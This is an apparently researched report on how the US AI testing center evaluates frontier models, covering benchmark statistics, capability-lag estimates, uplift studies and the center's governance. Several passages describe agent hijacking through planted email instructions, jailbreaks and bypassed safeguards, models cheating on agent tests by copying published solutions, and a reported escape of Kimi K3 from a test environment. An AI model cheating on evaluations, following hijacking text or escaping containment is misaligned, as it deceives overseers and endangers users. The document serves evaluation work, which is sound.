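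Statistics offices do evaluate one kind of AI system, the kind they use in their own work. Much of that work is coding, which here means assigning written answers to categories. For example, when a respondent writes "I look after the machines at a bottling plant", someone has to choose one of several hundred occupation codes. Machine learning can do this faster, but any systematic error would go straight into official figures.

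Around 2020 statisticians from several national offices drew up a Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It has five criteria:

- Explainability: people can understand how the algorithm gets from its inputs to its output.
- Accuracy: the results are close to the true values.
- Reproducibility: the same data and the same code give the same results.
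- Timeliness: the office can produce the figures soon enough, counting the time it takes to develop the algorithm.
- Cost effectiveness: the accuracy is worth what it costs.

Accuracy is the hardest to check, because the "true" code is usually the one a clerk chose. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics faced this problem when it automated the coding in its survey of workplace injuries, which collects around 300,000 written descriptions a year. Staff assign each description codes for the worker's occupation, the injury, the part of the body and the cause. The bureau trained its programs on past descriptions and their codes. To test the programs, it had experts code about 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes, then scored both the programs and its ordinary staff against the experts' answers.

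In 2017 the bureau tested a neural network that made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the staff and 24% fewer than the simpler program already in use. If the staff had got 30 codes in 100 wrong, the network would have got about 18 wrong. The network had learned from the staff's codes but made fewer errors than they did, since one clerk's mistakes tend to be outweighed by thousands of better examples.

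The bureau phased in the programs, which assigned about 5% of the codes in 2014 and more than 85% by 2019. A program codes a case only when its confidence score is above a threshold, and people code the rest. People are still needed because a program trained on old descriptions has no examples of a new occupation.

The bureau evaluated the AI system carefully, using a human baseline and a reference it built for the purpose. As in NIST's face recognition tests, the task was narrow and the test cases resembled real ones. The UNECE criteria are harder to apply to a general-purpose model that the office doesn't own. An office that codes occupations with a commercial chatbot can measure the chatbot's accuracy, but it can't guarantee reproducibility if the developer later replaces the model.

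## How the US government's AI testing center evaluates frontier models

The US government set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to measure what the newest models can do, which surveys of businesses can't measure. Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that gave NIST much of the work on AI testing methods. The institute was to write testing guidelines, study the risks of the most capable models and test those models itself, but it had no power to make developers cooperate.

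In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then its work had moved towards competition with China. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, assessing "U.S. and adversary SI [super intelligence] systems" and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

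### What early access provides

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. That November and December, the institute published its first results, from tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it ran jointly with its British counterpart. o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity exercises, and the best older model solved 35%. With so few tasks, each score has a 95% sampling interval of about ±15 points, so the ten-point lead was weak evidence that o1 was better.

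Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but the public has seen only a handful. Most of those cover Chinese open-weight models, which the center could download without permission.

Early access lets the centre find problems before customers do and test versions of models that customers never get. Commercial models run behind filters that block dangerous requests, and on a hacking test a blocked request looks like a failure by the model. When CAISI measured the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in summer 2026, it used versions with these outer filters switched off. An evaluator with an ordinary account would probably have underestimated the models' capabilities.

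When CAISI tests a model on the developer's computers, it has to send its secret questions there. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that stays private. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organisations will look for ways to run a test when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential.

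### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It used 19 benchmarks to compare them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, but the margins varied widely. In the scores CAISI reprinted that December, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and V3.1 solved 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Opus 4 scored 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89.0%.

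The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents built on the American models. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's refusals. When the jailbreak was used, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

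DeepSeek's models also cost more to use. One American model did similar work for 35% less on average. Many people had assumed the opposite because DeepSeek has a low price per token (a token is a short piece of text, the unit developers charge by). But a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it needs many more tokens.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

DeepSeek released a much stronger model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

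| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Breaking into practice systems | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
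| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Estimated capability | All of the above | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The bottom row comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model i has a capability θᵢ, a task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

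pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates capabilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the observed successes and failures, which for this chart came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can place models on one scale even when they haven't all taken the same tests. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area.

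CAISI then converted the capabilities to a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

To convert the difference in points into a lag in months, CAISI plotted each model's capability against its release date and fitted one line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier.

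CAISI gave no uncertainty interval for its eight-month estimate, but its figures allow a rough one. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 reached 999 in February 2026, the frontier rose by about 33 points a month. At that rate, the ±28 points on V4 Pro's score correspond to less than a month either way.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Even in CAISI's table, V4 Pro scored slightly above Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. It fell far behind on the puzzles, the program rewriting and the hacking exercises. These three benchmarks account for most of the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month one.

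Those three results have two likely explanations, which could both be true. V4 Pro's scores on public tests may overstate its ability, because DeepSeek could have trained on those tests but not on the puzzles or PortBench, which aren't public. Or V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions. The hacking result fits the second explanation better because CAISI lists that benchmark as public. The hacking result is also the least certain of the three, since CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to estimate the rest.

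Another weakness of the method is that it treats capability as a single quantity. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking gets one number in between, so the lag in months doesn't reflect the difference between the two skills. A minister worried about cyberattacks would do better to look at a lag calculated for hacking alone.

### GLM-5.2 and a separate estimate for hacking

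CAISI calculated one for the next model it evaluated, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Its hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each score with a standard error, some of which appear below. The range from two standard errors below a score to two above it is roughly the 95% confidence interval.

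| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker likes.

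To get the best performance from GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. For mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced the scores Z.ai had published for two benchmarks.

The safeguards results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks in the safeguards test, which involve much the same work without a stated criminal purpose. It resisted all the published hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, a large improvement on DeepSeek's models in 2025. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results show only how easy it is to misuse the model by prompting.

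### Kimi K3, tested in a week

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of its hacking ability a week later, before people could download the model. They could run only a few tests because of the way the model was hosted. They based their overall estimate on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider interval than the estimates for the other models.

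Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the best American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The best American models were able to run code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers and a 32-step route to the attacker's goal. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole route in one of its ten attempts, which proves that it can do so, but one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that the network had no defenders, no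 penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately built in.

The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9 earlier that month. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it if that error is right. The testers may have changed the setup or the number of attempts, but neither publication explains the difference. It is too small to affect any conclusion about Kimi K3, but the stated error evidently left out something that can change the score by two or three points.

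### Objections to the evaluations

The evaluations of Chinese models have drawn criticism, mainly for their framing. When the DeepSeek results came out, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes modified open-weight models, called the evaluation a political attack presented as science and pointed out that it contained no evidence of back doors or spyware.

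He was right that the main findings included none. DeepSeek's weak resistance to hijacking is a real problem for someone who lets a model read their email, but it's a design flaw, and a commerce secretary who groups it with the dangers of "foreign AI" invites readers to suspect something worse. Part of the evaluation was also one-sided by design. CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Its test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, found agreement with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. That is useful, but a test that covers only one government's narratives can't show which models are more politically slanted overall.

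CAISI's later findings suggest that it did not simply write what the secretary wanted. In May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model, on five of seven benchmarks. In July it published results showing that GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute also found open-weight models closing the gap in hacking this year.

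A fairer complaint is that CAISI's 2026 safeguards tests compared American commercial models with their outer filters on to Chinese models without any added filters. People would actually encounter the models this way, as CAISI said. The results show which product is easier to misuse, but readers could easily misread them as showing which company better trained its model to refuse.

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, which is a good reply to the charge that it picked tasks on which Chinese models do badly. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which results to put in its own report. But CAISI's commitment evidently applied to one evaluation at a time. Between May and July, CAISI dropped abstract puzzles, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and added ExploitBench. Because the benchmarks changed, the drop in the lag from eight months for one model to six for the next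 is weaker evidence of catching up than it appears.

The limits on computing are also disputable. CAISI gives every model the same token budget on a task, which is fair in one sense, but models differ in how many tokens they need and what those tokens cost. An attacker with a cheap model could afford to run it for longer. Users raised this objection about Kimi K3, which uses a lot of tokens and may have reached the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones while still making progress. The British institute has acknowledged that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. Running the same test at several budgets would show how much the limit affects the results.

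Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, suggest that the gap in hacking ability was short by then. Z.ai released the model in August 2026, and CAISI ranked it in September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks on its own. It came out only four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model with that ability. The researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in finding weak safeguards, but anyone can download the model and check the result.

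### Practices for benchmarks and a model for the statistics

The centre also writes guidance for other evaluators. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from early 2026, covers automated benchmarks, which a computer can run and score without human participants. It explains how to choose a benchmark, run the tests and report the results. It starts from the principle that evaluators should decide what they want to know before they pick a test. Many evaluators instead begin with a popular benchmark and work out afterwards what the score might mean.

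The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes from NIST AI 800-3, a companion paper on statistics. For ExploitBench, benchmark accuracy is a model's success with the 41 V8 flaws tested. Generalized accuracy is its success with similar V8 flaws in general, which is less certain because another 41 might be harder. Neither measures how well the model would attack a hospital's database.

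The paper's main advice is to state a statistical model openly, because every interval depends on assumptions and an evaluator who just averages the scores makes some implicitly. One option, a generalized linear mixed model, uses nearly the same formula as CAISI's capability scale, with the log-odds of success equal to capability minus difficulty, but also assumes that the difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution. The evaluator estimates that distribution from the benchmark, then averages the AI model's chance of success over it to get the generalized accuracy.

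This can make the intervals narrower, because the results of 20 models on a question show a good deal about how hard it is. The narrower intervals are reliable only if the assumptions hold. If one developer trained its model on half of the questions, those questions are easy for that model alone, and a single difficulty estimate for each question won't fit the results. If the evaluator has written down the statistical model, both the evaluator and critics can check for such misfits.

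### When a model cheats

Statistics can't correct a score that a model got by cheating. In agent tests, where a model works through many steps with tools, it sometimes looks up a published solution. Suppose a model passes 100 of 200 hacking exercises but copied ten of the answers. Its score is 50% when it should be 45%, and more test runs would only make the wrong figure look more precise. The error also differs between models, since one may look for shortcuts far more often than another.

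A model can earn the same score by cheating as by solving a task honestly, so evaluators have to read the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the model did. A large evaluation produces far more transcripts than people can read. According to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, CAISI therefore uses AI tools to search them, and in December 2025 it published what it had learned about finding and fixing cases of cheating. The search tools make mistakes, so evaluators need to know how many cheats the tools miss and how many honest solutions they flag. Evaluators can estimate both by having people read a random sample of transcripts.

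### Testing people with and without the model

A benchmark measures what a model does alone, but governments often want to know what a person could do with its help. One open question in AI measurement, according to Keller and colleagues, is whether AI can improve people's ability to carry out physical tasks such as realistic biological laboratory work. Researchers use uplift studies to try to answer such questions.

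On 24 November 2026 the centre, by then called CAISSI, issued NIST SP 2400-801, a draft on how to run such studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

The basic design is the one Allen Astin used for the battery additive in 1952, with a randomly chosen half of the volunteers getting the model. People are more difficult than batteries. They know whether they have the model, so those without it may give up sooner, and they differ widely in skill. Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a laboratory task, and 20 of the 50 with the model succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 without it. The uplift is 40% − 20%, or 20 percentage points, and the 95% interval is

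20 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) × 100 ≈ 20 ± 17.5 points.

The true uplift could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points, so the risk might be trivial or serious. Halving the interval would take four times as many volunteers. Such laboratory studies can also take weeks or months, and the developer may replace the model before the results are ready. Shared methods would at least let researchers combine several small studies, which they can't do reliably when each team defines success differently.

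### Where NIST's habits show

Much of this work didn't need a metrology institute. CAISI runs its agent tests on Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up outside NPL, its metrology institute. The method behind the capability scale comes from psychology, and a university developed ExploitBench. Careful private evaluators also publish error bars, choose their tests in advance and read transcripts. CAISI got access to models with their filters off through agreements with developers, which any trusted government body could have signed.

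NIST's habits show most clearly in how CAISI checks and describes its setup. Before testing anything else, CAISI reproduces a score the developer has published, much as a laboratory checks a hardness machine on a certified block, except that here the developer supplies the reference value. CAISI also reports the numerical precision at which it ran GLM-5.2, the token budgets, the mathematics prompt and which safeguards were on. Another laboratory could repeat most of the public tests from that description. Many developers publish much less about their own scores.

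CAISI's reporting of uncertainty doesn't yet meet the standard that metrologists set themselves. GPT-5.5 answered all 30 questions in one mathematics benchmark, and CAISI recorded its score as 100.0 ± 0.0. That may be fine as a description of those 30 questions, but it can't be right as an estimate for similar questions, because a model that fails one in twelve would still get all 30 right about 7% of the time. The unexplained change in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also suggests that CAISI understates uncertainty, since its stated errors cover little besides the sampling of tasks or attempts.

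CAISI has the servers, models and statistical method to measure how much the prompt, token budget, agent software and choice of benchmarks each change the result, and to give a single interval for the lag. For V4 Pro, that interval would probably have been several months wide, mostly because of the benchmarks, which would have made the estimate of "about eight months" much harder to quote on its own.

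## Who controls the US testing center and what it may publish

The Commerce Department, not a statute, created the US center that tested DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3, so a commerce secretary can rename it, change its tasks or replace its director without asking Congress. In 2026 the center had three heads in about three months. White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model reviews, and by November some of its staff were reporting to the White House.

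### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, then called CAISI, but he left after four days. Mitchell (2026) reported on 23 April, in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department said it had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Both accounts could be true, since the department may have turned to Fall after the White House objected.

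The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply chain risk because Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". An agency has fair reasons not to let a developer's former employee judge that developer's models, but it can usually address them by keeping the person out of those evaluations.

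Fall led CAISI when it signed up three more developers in May. He called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### A classified benchmark at the NSA

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the central role in testing models for hacking ability. In May he had called off signing an earlier version hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The earlier version asked developers for access 90 days before release, which the final order shortened to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

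The process has four steps.

1. The NSA measures a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
2. If the model passes a threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer for access to the model up to 30 days before its wider release. The developer may refuse.
4. Selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, also get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

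Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that only the third step is voluntary. A company can stay out of the programme, he wrote, but "you can't decline the label", and it can't see or contest the benchmark behind it. The NSA also decides whether to tell the developer the result.

The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but a developer may not feel free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. It also notes that the order provided no new money and left officials to define "covered frontier model" by 1 August.

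The order gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a minor part. The Congressional Research Service lists NIST among the agencies working on how companies disclose their models, but not among those building the benchmark. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The overlap was partial, because the order deals with hacking and CAISI also tests for biological and chemical weapons risks.

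### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

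Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked on 30 June for CAISI to be free to publish "to the extent possible". He wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the letter, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests. He added that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

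Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, also became the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't done so by 8 November.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, and asked why. He also asked why CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies, and whether it would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it had reportedly stopped publishing those results. Khanna thought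 the lack of a permanent director was especially dangerous because Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment that month and reached the open internet.

### A new name and new managers

CAISI became CAISSI that autumn, under Trump's order on the term "super intelligence". In early October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar.

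The change in who managed the center's staff mattered more than the change of name. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official told the site that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That would have been around April, when Burns left, so the White House was probably helping to run the center before the June order.

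The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account describes a legal transfer. CAISSI was still part of NIST when it issued its draft on uplift studies on 24 November.

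### Which publications stopped

The center continued to publish some work in the months after the June instruction, although the Associated Press also reported that it had stopped publishing its research. CAISI released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and its ranking of GLM-5.3 in September. The draft on uplift studies came out 16 days after the Associated Press story.

| Kind of output | What happened after 9 June 2026 |
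|---|---|
| Separate reports on American models | Stopped, if the accounts of the June instruction are right; rare before |
| Propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Stopped, according to reports cited by Khanna |
| Documents about testing agreements with companies | Taken down, according to reports cited by Khanna |
| Capabilities and safeguards of Chinese models | Continued in July and September |
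| Guidance on test methods | Continued, with a draft in November |

Either the instruction never covered Chinese models' capabilities or officials made exceptions for them. Its exact scope is uncertain because the accounts come from unnamed sources. The instruction was supposed to be temporary, but no separate report on an American model seems to have appeared since the order's main deadlines passed on 1 August.

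Some results for American models still came out, because the GLM-5.2 assessment used those models for comparison. But the public lost the prospect of a full report on an American model, including how well its safeguards work. The public had seen few such reports before, and the Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

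The loss of the propaganda results is harder to explain. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration itself told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

### What secrecy protects

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticizes the June order but gives a good reason for classifying the benchmark. If it were public, adversaries could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). Publishing a threshold could also let developers adjust a model to score just below it, and publishing a detailed report on what a model found could point criminals to software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

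Hickok objects that nobody outside the NSA can check its decisions. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. She also expects freedom of information requests to fail. Researchers and smaller companies therefore can't learn where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. By contrast, the government assesses drugs and vehicles against published criteria and keeps records that courts and outside experts can eventually review.

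She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems. They have some reason not to, given its part in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator.

There is a strong case for keeping test questions and working attacks secret, but a much weaker one for keeping scores secret. The Kimi K3 assessment reported how far the model got through a simulated company network without showing anyone how to break into a real one. Publishing scores also exposes errors. Readers could notice the unexplained change in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score only because both figures were public. A similar discrepancy in a classified benchmark might decide whether a model gets the NSA's label, and no outsider would notice it.

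None of the security arguments applies to the propaganda results, because knowing how often a Chinese model repeats the Communist Party's position on Taiwan doesn't help anyone attack a computer or make a weapon.

### Influence and interference

The argument for moving the center closer to the White House is that its results would have more influence. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. When there are only 30 days to examine a model, a finding loses much of its value if it takes two weeks to reach the right official.

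Supporters also hope that closeness will bring the center more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Its budget had not grown by November, although federal budgets are slow to change.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such jobs. No altered result has come to light. Withholding results is the more immediate risk, since Cairncross reportedly helped stop the center's reports and would now supervise some of the people who produce them.

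Such interference is also harder to detect than the AD-X2 affair of 1953, when the commerce secretary had to demand a director's resignation and the newspapers found out within a week. An official who informally advises against publishing a test leaves much less evidence, especially if nobody outside knows the test took place.

The center could have influence without reporting to the White House. One bill in Congress would keep it in NIST but include its director in White House meetings on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

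### Bills to give the center a basis in law

Three proposals from 2026 would write the center into law, and each would give it a different job. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February. Under the bill, the center would mainly help companies and agencies develop voluntary testing practices.

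The AI Security and Innovation Act, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, focuses on security testing. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which revises the bill, provides for classified and unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. It also calls for regular comparisons between American models and those of foreign adversaries.

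Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan went furthest in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, the center would become almost a regulator, licensing private auditors, reviewing their reports on frontier developers and referring possible violations to the attorney general.

| | Senate bill (S. 3952) | House bill (H.R. 9363) | Great American AI Act draft |
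|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Voluntary testing practices | Security evaluations | Evaluations and oversight of auditors |
| Place in government | NIST | NIST, with an optional study of moving it | Commerce Department; NIST not specified |
| Money | No sum in the section creating the center | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Publication | May release aggregated, anonymous information | Director may publish evaluations | Must publish periodic summaries of audit findings, with redactions |
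| Expiry | None in the section creating the center | After five years | After three years |
| Stage reached | Introduced | Approved in committee, 29–0 | Discussion draft |

The sums are ceilings, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that even the proposed increases might be too small. The bill also lets the center hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal federal pay rules. Obernolte proposed removing that limit but withdrew that amendment too.

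The Great American draft would let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers. The fees would make it less dependent on Congress but partly dependent on the companies it oversees. Two limits would reduce that risk. The center would have to set the fees by a formal rule and charge no more than its costs, and a company couldn't stop paying after a bad result.

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. In September, the Senate bill was still listed as introduced, although an earlier version had cleared committee in 2024. The committee had unanimously approved H.R. 9363, but the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Part of the Great American draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. It mostly sets duties for developers, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports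 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

None of the proposals requires the center to publish its results for a named model. Both House texts forbid it to release information a company supplied unless the company agrees. The center can download Chinese open-weight models without anyone's help, so it would remain freer to report on them than on closed American ones.

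H.R. 9363 would make publication the director's decision, with NIST's usual internal review where practicable. But the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term like the four-year term of the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Under the bill, a director who wanted to publish in June 2026 would have had the legal authority to do so, but the department could still have replaced him as quickly as it replaced Burns.

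## Britain and France: metrology institutes beside new AI security institutes

Britain and France also have public institutes for testing advanced AI, but unlike the United States, they did not put them inside their metrology institutes. Britain recruited a new team within a ministry. France made its metrology institute, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), one of four members of a joint institute that is not a separate legal entity.

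### Why Britain built a new team in 2023

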